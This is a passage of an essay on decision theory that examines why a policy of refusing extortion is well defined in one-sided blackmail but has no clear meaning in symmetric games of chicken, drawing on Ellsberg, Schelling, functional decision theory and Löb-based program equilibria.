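# Why refusing to give in to extortion has no clear meaning in symmetric chicken

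## Chicken, extortion and the argument for refusing threats

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if both hold firm. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if nobody swerves they collide. Game theorists use it to model standoffs such as a nuclear crisis or a long strike.

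Extortion is a different kind of conflict from chicken. An extortionist gets a concession by threatening a harm that he would not otherwise choose to inflict, such as publishing compromising photographs unless he is paid. Some decision theorists (people who study what it is rational to choose) advise his victims to adopt a refusal policy, a settled rule of never giving in to a threat. They argue that anyone who can foresee the refusal will then have no reason to make the threat.

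The advice to refuse extortion is clear enough when only one party makes demands. It is much less clear in chicken, because each driver can describe the other as the one making the threat, and a driver who "refuses to give in" does exactly what the other would call threatening. Whether the advice has a definite meaning in chicken depends on why it is good advice against an extortionist.

### One-sided extortion

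Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a lecture he gave in March 1959, drew up a small game for studying threats. The target of a demand can comply or resist. The threatener can accept the target's resistance or punish it. Some illustrative numbers, in units of how much each party cares about the outcome, make the game easier to reason about:

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
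|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | 0 |
| Demand, and the target complies | −10 | +10 |
| Demand, the target resists, the threatener punishes | −50 | −5 |
| Demand, the target resists, the threatener accepts | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the target has already resisted, and the threatener loses 5 by punishing but nothing by accepting. Accepting is then his best choice, so a target who expects him to make it will resist. Ellsberg thought threats in general were inherently implausible for this reason, since carrying one out usually harms the threatener, and he listed four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational).

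Suppose the threatener has managed one of these, so that punishment will certainly follow resistance. The target now gets −10 by complying and −50 by resisting, so he complies. The threatener foresees this, makes the demand and collects 10.

Suppose the target refuses no matter how tightly the threatener has bound himself, and the threatener knows this. The threatener then can't get the 10. If he makes a demand, the target will refuse, and he will end on −5 if he punishes the target or 0 if he backs down. He would also get 0 by making no demand. An empty bluff and silence therefore tie, but any small disadvantage to making the demand breaks the tie. He leaves the target alone, and the target ends on 0 instead of −10.

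The threatener can be deterred without being certain that the target will refuse. Suppose he has bound himself to punish refusal and thinks the target will comply with probability *q*. With these payoffs, the demand is worth 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) to him, which is positive only if *q* is above one third, so he expects to lose by threatening a target who he thinks will refuse more than two times in three.

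This all depends on the first row of the table, "No demand", which supplies the baseline for judging whether a proposal is a threat (it makes the other side worse off) or an offer (it makes the other side better off). Measured from that baseline of 0, the target loses 10 by complying and 50 by resisting. Measured from the punishment, the same deal looks generous, because the target gives up 10 to avoid losing 50 and both parties gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, notes that the payoffs of extortion are equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade. The essay distinguishes the two by a "default option", a notion its author concedes is vague. The vagueness does little harm in one-sided extortion, because the threatener could plainly have made no demand.

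### The payoffs of chicken

In chicken each player has two moves, Dare (hold firm) and Swerve (yield), and both players move at the same time. If both Dare, they crash. The standard payoffs are these, with player A's number first in each cell:

| | B Dares | B Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A Dares** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A Swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A player should Swerve if they expect the other to Dare, since −1 beats −100, and Dare if they expect the other to Swerve, since 5 beats 0. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning pairs of definite moves where neither player gains by changing only their own move. In one, A Dares and B Swerves, and in the other, A Swerves and B Dares. Each player prefers the one in which they Dare. The payoffs are the same for both players, so they favour neither.

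There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. For A to be willing to randomise, the two moves must be worth the same to A, and that fixes how often B must Dare. Let B Dare with probability *p*. Then A's expected payoffs are

- from Daring: −100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 105*p*
- from Swerving: −1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = −*p*

Setting 5 − 105*p* equal to −*p* gives *p* = 5/104, or about 4.8%. By symmetry, A Dares equally often. The two crash about once in 433 games, and each averages roughly −0.05, slightly worse than if both always Swerved.

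The 4.8% is also a threshold for choosing a move. A player should Swerve if they think the other is more than 4.8% likely to Dare, and should Dare if they think the chance is lower. Because the crash is so much worse than the loss of face, even a modest suspicion that the other player is stubborn makes yielding the better bet. This gives both players a motive to look stubborn.

### Commitment

A commitment is a binding choice of future action, made so that others will respond to it. In the standard example, a driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see. If player A does this, A can only Dare. B has seen it and gets −100 for Daring or −1 for Swerving, so B Swerves, and A gets 5 because it gave up the option to Swerve.

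Thomas Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends on what the other decides, and because both usually share an interest in avoiding some mutually ruinous outcome. A threat has to be credible to work, and its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the threatener. A threatener can make a doubtful threat credible by committing to it. In Schelling's military examples, a state stretches a "trip wire" across the enemy's path of advance, or makes carrying out the threat a matter of national honour, so that backing down would be worse for the state than going ahead.

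Schelling added two conditions. A threat of destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies, since otherwise the enemy gains nothing by complying. The target must also respond to incentives, and Schelling observed that threats often cannot control madmen and small children. In the extortion game, this unresponsiveness is an advantage, because the threatener gains nothing by threatening a target who will not respond.

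Both targets and threateners can therefore make commitments. A potential victim can announce publicly that she never pays, so that paying would damage her reputation as well as cost her money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the American government's declared policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. An extortionist commits to a later punishment that he would rather not carry out, whereas a driver in chicken commits to Dare, which she would happily choose anyway if the other driver were going to Swerve. She also lacks a "no demand" move to fall back on.

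### The argument for a refusal policy

Anyone who expects further threats has an ordinary reason to refuse the current one. Paying shows others that threats work, so giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000. The decision theorists who recommend refusal make the stronger claim that an agent should often refuse even if nobody is watching and no further threat will come.

The argument for refusing threats is directed against causal decision theory, the standard view in academic philosophy, which says that an agent should choose the act with the best expected consequences and treat whatever the act cannot affect as fixed. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code. The researcher has a virus that would cost the agent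 and himself at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, only a payment of $100 million from the agent within a day will stop it. He will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory pays once the virus is deployed, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he deploys the virus.

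Causal decision theory gives a different answer to whoever builds the agent. A builder who chooses an agent for the consequences of that choice should build one that refuses, because the researcher will then not deploy the virus. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, and the best policy here differs from the best act once the virus has been deployed.

An updateless agent resolves the conflict in favour of the policy that looked best under its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it received any evidence. In these games the prior is mainly about how other players behave. The agent still knows the virus is there, but it does not use that fact to reconsider the policy. Wei Dai first set out updateless decision theory in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

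In the extortion game, whether refusal is the better policy depends on the target's prior. Suppose the target thinks it will face a demand with probability *c* if its policy is to comply and *r* if its policy is to refuse, and that punishment always follows refusal. Complying then has an expected payoff of −10*c* and refusing has one of −50*r*, so refusing is better only if *r* is less than a fifth of *c*. The argument for refusal still holds if a threatener occasionally misjudges a refuser. It fails if the threatener makes the same demands of everybody, out of malice or stupidity, because *r* then equals *c* and the refuser takes the larger loss each time it faces a demand.

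Functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, adds an account of why the refusal should affect the prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure. If a blackmailer predicts an agent by working through an accurate model of its reasoning, the same procedure runs in both the agent and the model. The agent should therefore choose the output that would lead to the best outcome given that it occurs in both places. The prediction matches the choice because the same procedure produces both, just as two working calculators agree on a sum without one influencing the other, so no signal has to travel back in time.

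This matters when a commitment would come too late. In a variant from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher copies the agent's original code first, and the agent can then modify itself into a refuser before he decides about the virus. A causal agent does not modify itself, because it reasons that the change cannot affect the copy, which the researcher uses to make his prediction. A functional agent reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it becomes a refuser. The researcher foresees this and gives up.

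In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that, unless the agent wires her $1,000, will publish information costing them $1,000,000 each. She starts it only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly predicts 0.09% of the time that a refuser will pay, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. The functional agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the letter and can tell that this is one of the rare mistakes. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the same agent would pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since the two policies break even at 0.1%.) The inequality is the same as in the extortion game, with a ratio of 1,000 instead of five. The theory thus supports refusing when refusing makes threats sufficiently rare, which is a little weaker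 than "never give in".

The weak point, I would say if pressed by these examples alone, is the stipulation about the blackmailer.

The threatener responds to the agent's policy, and the agent never has to respond to hers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the case where each side can read the other's source code, and finds no obvious solution. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. But it seems equally plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to punish, and the target foresees that and gives in. An updateless target can decide to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible, which removes the reason to produce such evidence. But a threatener can likewise ignore evidence of the target's resolve, and better prediction on both sides does not settle which of them gets to go first.

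### When the letter has already arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, rejects the recommendation itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks you to imagine that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz says you should of course pay. Perhaps people who refuse rarely receive such letters, he argues, but you have received one, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a refuser can end up in this position. He also stipulates that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing sends no useful signal to future blackmailers.

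The tiny payment makes the example less decisive than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay $1 only when its refusal makes blackmail more than a million times rarer. It would therefore pay a blackmailer who misjudges one refuser in ten thousand. But the objection still holds with different numbers. In the extortion game, a target who already faces a demand from a threatener certain to punish gets −10 by complying and −50 by refusing, however rarely refusers face demands.

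Defenders reply that the target is wrong to take its situation as given. In a comment that a reader quoted beneath the post, one defender argued that when you hold the letter, you might be the version of you in the blackmailer's prediction, and that your choice determines whether you are that version or the real one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, that nothing he does could make him hypothetical, and that he sees no argument that any of this should affect what it is rational to do. He also grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

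Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare how people do after an extortion letter arrives or over a whole lifetime. Someone who pays after receiving the letter does better than someone who refuses, but a known refuser may do better over a lifetime because fewer letters come. Schwarz accepts that the lifetime comparison is sensible for an engineer designing an agent, but he doubts that it tells the agent what to choose once the letter has arrived.

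He can also build a refuser by giving a causal agent enough pride that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. In the extortion game, the humiliation of complying would have to lower the agent's payoff by more than 40, making compliance worse than −50. The agent then refuses because it prefers to, and a threatener who knows this leaves it alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the same idea for an artificial agent, which could publicly change its own goals so that giving in to blackmail is itself a serious loss. The two camps can therefore build agents that behave alike towards blackmailers while disagreeing about whether an agent without such pride should give in. They also agree that the behaviour works because the blackmailer expects a refusal and can choose to make no demand.

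## Two players who both refuse to yield

Chicken has no move that corresponds to making no demand. A driver can Dare or Swerve, and either move affects what the other driver gets. If B Dares, B gets −100 when A Dares and 5 when A Swerves, so A's choice changes B's payoff by 105. If B Swerves, A's choice still changes B's payoff by 1.

Swerve might seem to be the move that leaves B alone, since B is always better off when A Swerves. But Swerve is also the concession B wants, and a player with a refusal policy has resolved not to make it. Four different things that people do in an extortion case become two moves in chicken:

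| In extortion | In chicken |
|---|---|
| The threatener makes a demand | Dare |
| The threatener makes no demand | Swerve |
| The target refuses | Dare |
| The target complies | Swerve |

In the extortion game, an agent can easily avoid both making threats and giving in to them. In chicken, these aims conflict if the other player counts as a threatener, because A can avoid threatening B only by Swerving and avoid giving in to B only by Daring.

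Successful refusal also has a different payoff in chicken than in extortion. A target who deters an extortionist gets 0, the same as if he had never considered extorting her. Suppose A resolves to Dare in chicken, and B foresees this and Swerves. A gets 5 and B gets −1. Compared with both Swerving, A has gained 5 and B has lost 1, as if A had made a successful threat. A can reply that B wanted the same 5 and that A only declined to hand it over, and the payoffs fit either description.

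### What symmetry rules out

Suppose a definition of "threatener" uses only the payoffs. Given a game's payoff table, it picks out the player or players who are threatening. The names A and B are arbitrary, so swapping the players' names should swap the names in the verdict and change nothing else.

A definition can meet this requirement and still single out the extortionist in the extortion game, because swapping the players there produces a different table, in which the other person has the power to punish. In chicken, swapping the players gives back the same table. A definition that picked out only A would have to pick out only B after the swap, but because the table is unchanged, it would also have to keep picking out only A. Picking out only B leads to the same contradiction. The definition must therefore apply to both players or to neither.

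If both players count as threateners, a policy of refusing threats requires each of them to Dare, so they crash and get −100 each. If neither does, there is no threat to refuse and the policy gives no guidance. Each player then has to choose on some other ground, such as whether the other is more than 4.8% likely to Dare.

A definition of extortion that looks at the players' moves as well as their payoffs can single out a threatener only when the other player yields. If A Dares and B Swerves, it can call A the threatener, but B has already given in. If B refuses and Dares too, the outcome is symmetric, so the definition applies to both players or neither. Such a definition is therefore little use to a player deciding whether to yield.

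If a crash gave A a payoff of -100 and B a payoff of -99, the game would no longer be symmetric, and a definition based on payoffs could identify one of them as the extortionist. But it would be strange if a difference of 1 turned a deterrent into a threat. Real disputes usually have larger asymmetries as well. One driver may have reached the road first, or may have a history of backing down. The symmetry argument doesn't rule out a definition that uses such facts, but it shows that in symmetric chicken they must come from outside the payoffs.

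### Deterrence on one side, a threat on the other

An agent that refuses threats will usually also want to deter others, for example by committing to retaliate if attacked. Deterrence and threats both work through commitment. In chicken, A can describe its commitment to Dare as protection against being bullied, while B can describe A's commitment as a threat to crash unless B yields. B can also make the same commitment and call it protection.

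In many real cases people would distinguish a threat from a deterrent on moral grounds. Most would say that a robber who will blow up a bank unless the manager pays him is making a threat, and that a bank that has rigged its vault to explode during a robbery is deterring robbers. They are relying on a view about who owns the money. The argument for a refusal policy does not use such a view. It is supposed to work for agents with any preferences, including agents that don't care about property.

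Looking for a player who has visibly committed to not yielding doesn't make the threatener easier to identify. An updateless agent can hold firm without throwing away its steering wheel, so there may be no outward sign that it has committed.

### When each expects the other to adapt

A target who refuses all extortion and a threatener who punishes every refusal each rely on the other to adapt. In chicken, each player is both target and threatener.

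In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) described the mistake two players make if each chooses as though moving first, with the other seeing the move and responding. He set out the standard test of a rational strategy and a faulty test that resembles it.

- **Standard test:** Take the other player's best reply to your strategy. No alternative strategy of yours should do better against that same reply.
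- **Faulty test:** Take the other player's best reply to your strategy. No alternative strategy of yours should do better against the best reply to *that alternative*.

Dare and Swerve are each the best reply to the other, so both pass the standard test, and it doesn't determine which one a player should choose. Under the faulty test, Dare scores 5 and Swerve scores −1, so a player who applies it must Dare. If both players apply it, they crash.

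Gibbard traces the faulty test to a confusion between two conditionals. A player who thinks both drivers can work out the rational choice may reasonably believe "if I am going to drive straight on, the other driver expects me to". It doesn't follow that "if I *were* to drive straight on, the other driver would expect it, and so would swerve".

A functional decision theorist could answer that this last claim is sometimes true, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen whatever the player chose. The predicting blackmailer behaves this way. But the claim also requires the other driver to swerve when they foresee the move. If B is a refuser, B can predict A's Dare perfectly and still choose Dare.

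Choosing between policies instead of moves does not remove the difficulty. Suppose each player can adopt a fixed policy, which is to Dare no matter what, or a responsive policy, which is to make the best reply to a fixed one. Suppose also that each can see the other's policy, and that two responsive players both Swerve. The payoffs are then:

| | B is fixed | B is responsive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is fixed** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
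| **A is responsive** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

In chicken with the same payoffs, if A predicts that B will Swerve for a fixed Darer, A should become one. B can make the same prediction about A. A might protect itself by resolving never to Swerve for a fixed Darer, but that makes A a fixed Darer against B too. Swerving for fixed Darers encourages players to become one, but a player who refuses to Swerve will crash into any opponent who already is one.

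*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, an essay about how advanced AI systems might bargain, makes the same point about updateless agents. If two such agents each ignore what they know about the other's demand, they are "basically back to playing a game of simultaneous Chicken". The more each agent expected the other to Swerve, the more reason it has to Dare, and agents that reason alike may still have different expectations. The essay argues that a player who ignores the other's policy should not be very confident that the other will adapt to theirs.

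According to the essay, aggressive demands are likely to be the exception among such agents, since fewer opponents will accept them, and smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The essay objects to treating updatelessness as a guarantee.

One-sided extortion may involve asymmetries that favour refusal. For instance, targets have a reason to cooperate because each gains when the others make extortion unprofitable. This asymmetry does not carry over to chicken, where every target is also a potential threatener, so an alliance of targets would include everybody.

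### Refusing only a player who Dares

If both players always Dare, they are certain to crash. Somebody who refuses threats may instead intend to Dare if and only if the other player Dares. This rule is milder because it doesn't involve bullying a player who Swerves, though it still means never yielding to one who Dares.

When two such players meet, the rule allows both to Dare, for −100 each, or both to Swerve, for 0 each. It excludes only the outcomes where one Dares and the other Swerves, so it does not determine which payoff they will get.

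Against some opponents, no outcome is consistent with the rule. Suppose A follows it, while B always makes the best reply to A's move, Daring if A Swerves and Swerving if A Dares. If both Dare or both Swerve, B has not made the best reply. If only one Dares, A has broken its rule.

Gibbard discusses a game with the same structure, *ampeh*, which girls play in Ghana. Two players jump and land on one foot, and one tries to match the other's foot while the other tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots that play it without randomising and can each read the other's program. They cannot both predict each other in time, because one would then make a match and the other would prevent it. At least one robot must therefore fail to predict the other, even with full information about it.

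The instruction "Dare if and only if the other Dares" is therefore incomplete, because a player also needs to know what to do when they cannot work out the other's move.

### Programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that choose a move after reading each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot, introduced in the paper, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also represent statements about programs.

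Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the result in logic that a formal system can prove *P* if it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*".

The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma can be adapted to chicken, though the steps are worth checking because this extends the original result. Consider two programs that each Dare if they can prove that the other Dares, and otherwise Swerve. Let *a* be the statement that A's program Dares and *b* the statement that B's program Dares, and write □ for "it is provable that".

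1. By the way the programs work, □*b* implies *a*, and □*a* implies *b*. The formal system can prove this by examining the code.
2. So if □*a* and □*b* both hold, then *a* and *b* both hold.
3. A proof of "*a* and *b*" yields a proof of each part. So □(*a* and *b*) implies (*a* and *b*).
4. By Löb's theorem, "*a* and *b*" is provable.

Both programs therefore find the proof they are looking for, and they crash. Swapping Dare and Swerve in the same four steps shows that two programs that Swerve only on proof that the other Swerves will both Swerve. The derivation does not use the payoffs, so the result holds even though a crash is the worst outcome for both players.

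Barasz and colleagues let their programs search for proofs without limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, proved both results for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find proof that the other defects will both defect, and two that each defect unless they find proof that the other cooperates will both cooperate.

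A program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate ends up cooperating with itself. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about such a program, about 95% expected it to find no proof and defect against itself. Löb's theorem makes the proof possible by using a sentence that refers to its own proof, so that the prediction of cooperation becomes self-fulfilling. This avoids an endless regress in which each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on.

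In chicken, the program that gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt is consequently the one that crashes into its own kind:

| Opponent | Dares only on proof that the opponent Dares | Swerves only on proof that the opponent Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A program of the same kind | Crash | Both Swerve |
| A program that always Dares | Crash | Crash |
| A program that always Swerves | Both Swerve | Both Swerve |

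In this section, Swerve-on-proof is the program in the right-hand column and Dare-on-proof is the one in the middle column. Swerve-on-proof is a refuser in a strict sense because, if the formal system proves only truths, it never Swerves while its opponent Dares. Two players who both use Swerve-on-proof get 0 each, so refusing to yield does not by itself force a crash.

The arrangement is also stable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) tests a pair of FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma by checking that they cooperate and that neither side would gain by switching programs. A pair of Swerve-on-proof programs passes the same test in chicken. An opponent can get 5 only by Daring while Swerve-on-proof Swerves, which never happens, so the most it can get is 0, and another Swerve-on-proof program already gets that.

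Programs that always Dare are a more serious problem in chicken than programs that always defect are in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot makes its best reply when it defects against a program that always defects, but when Swerve-on-proof Dares against a program that always Dares, it gets −100 instead of the −1 it would get by swerving.

Suppose a fraction *f* of opponents always Dare, and the rest make the best reply to the program they meet, which can verify that they do. Swerve-on-proof gets −100 against the opponents that always Dare. Against the rest it gets 0, because both programs Swerve, so its average is −100*f*. A program that always Swerves gets −1, because everybody Dares against it. Swerve-on-proof is the better choice only if fewer than one opponent in a hundred always Dares.

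It is also unclear which program a refuser should write. Dare-on-proof and Swerve-on-proof are both reasonable attempts to implement "Dare if and only if the other Dares". They differ in which move requires a proof, and Barasz and colleagues observe that this difference determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs. The principle "Never give in to threats" does not specify which move should require a proof.

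Some natural ways of guarding against exploitation have bad results. Critch and colleagues consider a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. In chicken, such a program Dares if it can prove that its own Swerving would imply that the other player Dares. Two programs with this rule both Dare. If each instead Swerves when it can prove that its own Swerving implies the other's, they both Swerve.

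With unlimited proof searches, Swerve-on-proof Dares against Dare-on-proof and gets 5, while Dare-on-proof Swerves and gets −1. Each program departs from its default move only if it can prove that the other's search fails. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that some statement is unprovable would also prove the system consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Neither program therefore finds a proof, and each makes its default move. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome when the searches have a length limit, but leave it as an open problem.

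Critch and colleagues also apply their results to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then open their procedures to inspection, each may become confident that the other will defect, and both will defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions which expect to become more transparent should first move towards a policy of cooperating once they can verify that the other will cooperate. For two states in a standoff, the corresponding advice would be to respond to evidence about the other side by backing down rather than holding firm.

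### Exact copies

The players do not need to read each other's source code if each knows that the other is an exact copy in an identical situation. If the copies do not randomise, they must make the same move. Each gets −100 if both Dare and 0 if both Swerve, so a functional agent Swerves. The same reasoning that leads it to refuse a blackmailer who predicts its choice also leads it to Swerve against its copy.

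The copies can do very slightly better by randomising. Suppose that each Dares with the same probability *p*, and that their random choices are independent. They crash with probability *p*². Each player is the lone Darer with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the lone Swerver equally often. The average payoff to each is

−100*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 104*p*²

Each player's average payoff is highest at *p* = 1/52 (about 1.9%), where it is 1/26 (about 0.04). That probability is less than half the 4.8% in the mixed equilibrium, where the average payoff is about −0.05.

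When both players Dare one time in 52, they are not in equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Against such an opponent, Daring is worth about 2.98 and Swerving about −0.02, so a player who could change only their own move would Dare. An exact copy cannot make that change alone, because the other copy would make it too.

The copies do far better with a shared coin. If they agree that A Dares on heads and B Dares on tails, while the other Swerves, they never crash, and each averages (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which is 52 times as much. They could do almost as well with private coins and a way to exchange messages. Each tosses a coin ten times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. The player with the higher number Dares and the other Swerves. If the numbers match, which happens on average once in 1,024 games, both Swerve. Without the coins, messages would not help, because the copies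 would send each other the same message.

Most opponents are not exact copies of each other. The essay on AI bargaining notes that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, or consider different evidence about the other side important. The essay also distinguishes chicken, where the players want different outcomes, from problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they agree on an outcome to aim for and need a way to reach it. Programs that cooperate only with cooperators can provide that way.

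A coin toss could settle that disagreement, but a strict refuser cannot use one, because the loser has to Swerve against an opponent who is certain to Dare, and accept −1. Two players who never yield to a Darer can do no better than 0 each, because one can get 5 only if the other yields. To average 2 by tossing a coin, they would need to treat yielding after a fair toss differently from yielding to a threat, although the loser faces the same choice between −1 and −100 in both cases.

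## Tests that ask what the other player would otherwise have done

A player who is willing to yield after a fair coin toss, but never to a threat, has to be able to tell the two apart. Most proposed tests compare what the other player did with something they might have done instead. The alternative may be an outcome that counts as normal, or the move the other player would have made against someone no threat could influence. These tests mostly work on ordinary extortion.

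### A default outcome

Stuart Armstrong has written several posts about blackmail on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he repeats his view that extortion and trade offers differ little except in their "default point", the baseline compared with which a threat leaves the other side worse off.

In the extortion game, the threatener makes no demand by default, so the test correctly counts the demand as extortion. By contrast, a shopkeeper who asks £7 for a lamp is only making an offer, because a customer who refuses goes home with her money and no lamp, just as if she had never come in.

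The test's result doesn't depend on whether the demand is fair. Boycotters in the American civil rights movement threatened to stop buying from businesses that discriminated. If the default is that customers keep buying, some of those boycotts were extortion under this test, even though their cause was good.

Another LessWrong post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, defines blackmail in much the same way and then questions the definition. By the time a target has to decide, the blackmailer has made his demand and the default is no longer available, so it is odd for the default to determine the right response. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be the name people give to a feeling that they should not cooperate, produced by a mental process they don't understand. If so, people who follow the advice never to respond to blackmail are relying on that feeling to tell them which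 demands to refuse.

The default can also be hard to identify. In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, Armstrong imagines that one person agrees to make a car for another for £100. The contract doesn't specify a colour because the buyer, who prefers black, assumes that nobody would pay £150 for green paint when black costs £1. The maker then demands an extra £20 not to paint the car green. If the default is whatever the contract allows, the maker is selling a choice that the contract left open. If the default is the car that the buyer would have received if the maker had said nothing, the car is black and the maker is extorting £20.

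In chicken, everything depends on which of the four outcomes is the default:

| Default outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Who makes the other worse off by departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Both Swerve | 0, 0 | Both players |
| A Dares, B Swerves | 5, −1 | B only |
| A Swerves, B Dares | −1, 5 | A only |
| Crash | −100, −100 | Neither |

In the second row, if B departs from the default by Daring, A's payoff falls from 5 to −1 or −100, so B is the threatener. If A departs by Swerving, B gains. The third row is the same with the players swapped. The test therefore singles out one player only if the default already favours the other. Something outside the payoffs, such as custom, possession or morality, would have to establish that default.

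The first row is perhaps the most natural choice, and it makes both players extortionists. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* mentions a firefighters' strike where the union and city hall accuse each other of endangering the public. Another replies that this is a variant of chicken. If the default is that both sides yield, each side blackmails the other by holding firm, and everybody is being blackmailed if neither gives way.

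### Being known to refuse

The car paint case has a fairly clear answer if we look at the maker's costs instead of the contract. A maker who thought the buyer would never pay extra would use the £1 paint. This suggests replacing the default with a prediction of what the other player would do if they believed the target would not respond.

The prediction gives a simple test for telling extortion from trade, which is whether a reputation for not responding helps or hurts the person who has it. In the extortion game, a target who is known to refuse gets 0 instead of −10, so the reputation gains her 10. Now suppose the lamp is worth £10 to the customer, so that she gains £3 by buying it for £7. If the shopkeeper knows that she never buys anything, he makes no offer and she loses the £3. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* draws nearly the same line when he says he wants the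 threatener to pick somebody else but the trader to pick him.

In chicken, if B thinks that A will Swerve whenever B Dares, B Dares and A gets −1. If B thinks that A will Dare whatever happens, B Swerves and A gets 5. A gains 6 by being known not to respond, so by this test A is a target of extortion. The same calculation makes B a target too, so each player can correctly say that they should hold firm under this test.

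The calculation assumes that the other player adapts, so a player who is stubborn enough never counts as a threatener. This is a problem even in one-sided extortion. If an extortionist makes the same demand of everybody and always punishes refusal, his targets do better if they are known to comply, so the test classifies him as a trader. Likewise, in chicken, if B is certain to Dare, A gets −1 by being known to respond and −100 by being known not to, so B doesn't count as a threatener.

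It might be right to yield in those cases. If somebody is going to hit you whatever you do, you may be glad to pay him to hit less hard. But to use the test to decide when to hold firm, a player has to know whether the opponent will adapt, and in chicken each player is trying to find that out about the other.

### An act that is certain to fail

A different test is whether the act would still be worth doing for the threatener if the target were certain not to comply.

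An extortionist who punishes a refuser gets −5 instead of 0, so he is making a threat. A mortgage lender that repossesses a house after the borrower stops paying is usually protecting its own money. It would rather have the house than nothing, and it would repossess even if it knew that no warning would make this borrower pay. Its warning letter is therefore only a forecast of what it will do anyway, and someone with a refusal policy can pay the mortgage without breaking the policy.

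In chicken, Daring fails if the other player also Dares. B then gets −100 instead of the −1 it would get by Swerving. Daring is therefore not worth doing if it is certain to fail, so B is a threatener. The game is symmetric, so A is a threatener too.

Unlike the extortionist's punishment, Daring may be something a player wanted to do anyway. If B believed that A was about to pull over, Daring was B's best move. It still counts as extortion under the test, because the test covers only the case where A does not pull over.

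The test also misses threateners who enjoy causing the harm. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes a man who likes blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. He would blow it up even if he were certain you wouldn't pay, but the commenter insists that this is blackmail. Another commenter points out that the test would reward people for becoming sadistic, since their threats would then look like offers to refrain from something they wanted to do. The same commenter suggests that a target could assume nobody would have acquired the taste without expecting targets to respond to it. The test would then have to consider why the threatener has these preferences, as well as what they are.

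### The game of chicken inside a trade

Suppose an action would benefit P by 1 and harm Q by 100, and P demands 90 for not taking it. P would take the action even if Q were certain not to pay, so it isn't a threat under the certain-failure test. But demanding 90 to give up something worth 1 sounds a lot like blackmail.

One way to handle the case is to split it into a trade and blackmail. If they make no deal, P takes the action, which gives P 1 and Q −100. Any payment from Q to P between 1 and 100 would make both better off, and agreeing on one is an ordinary trade. The blackmail is P's threat to call off the deal unless Q pays 90, when a smaller payment is already available.

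The trade creates a total gain of 99 for them to divide. Suppose each can hold out for 89 of it or give way, and that they split it equally if both give way. Measured from no deal, with P's gain first, the payoffs are:

| | Q holds out | Q gives way |
|---|---|---|
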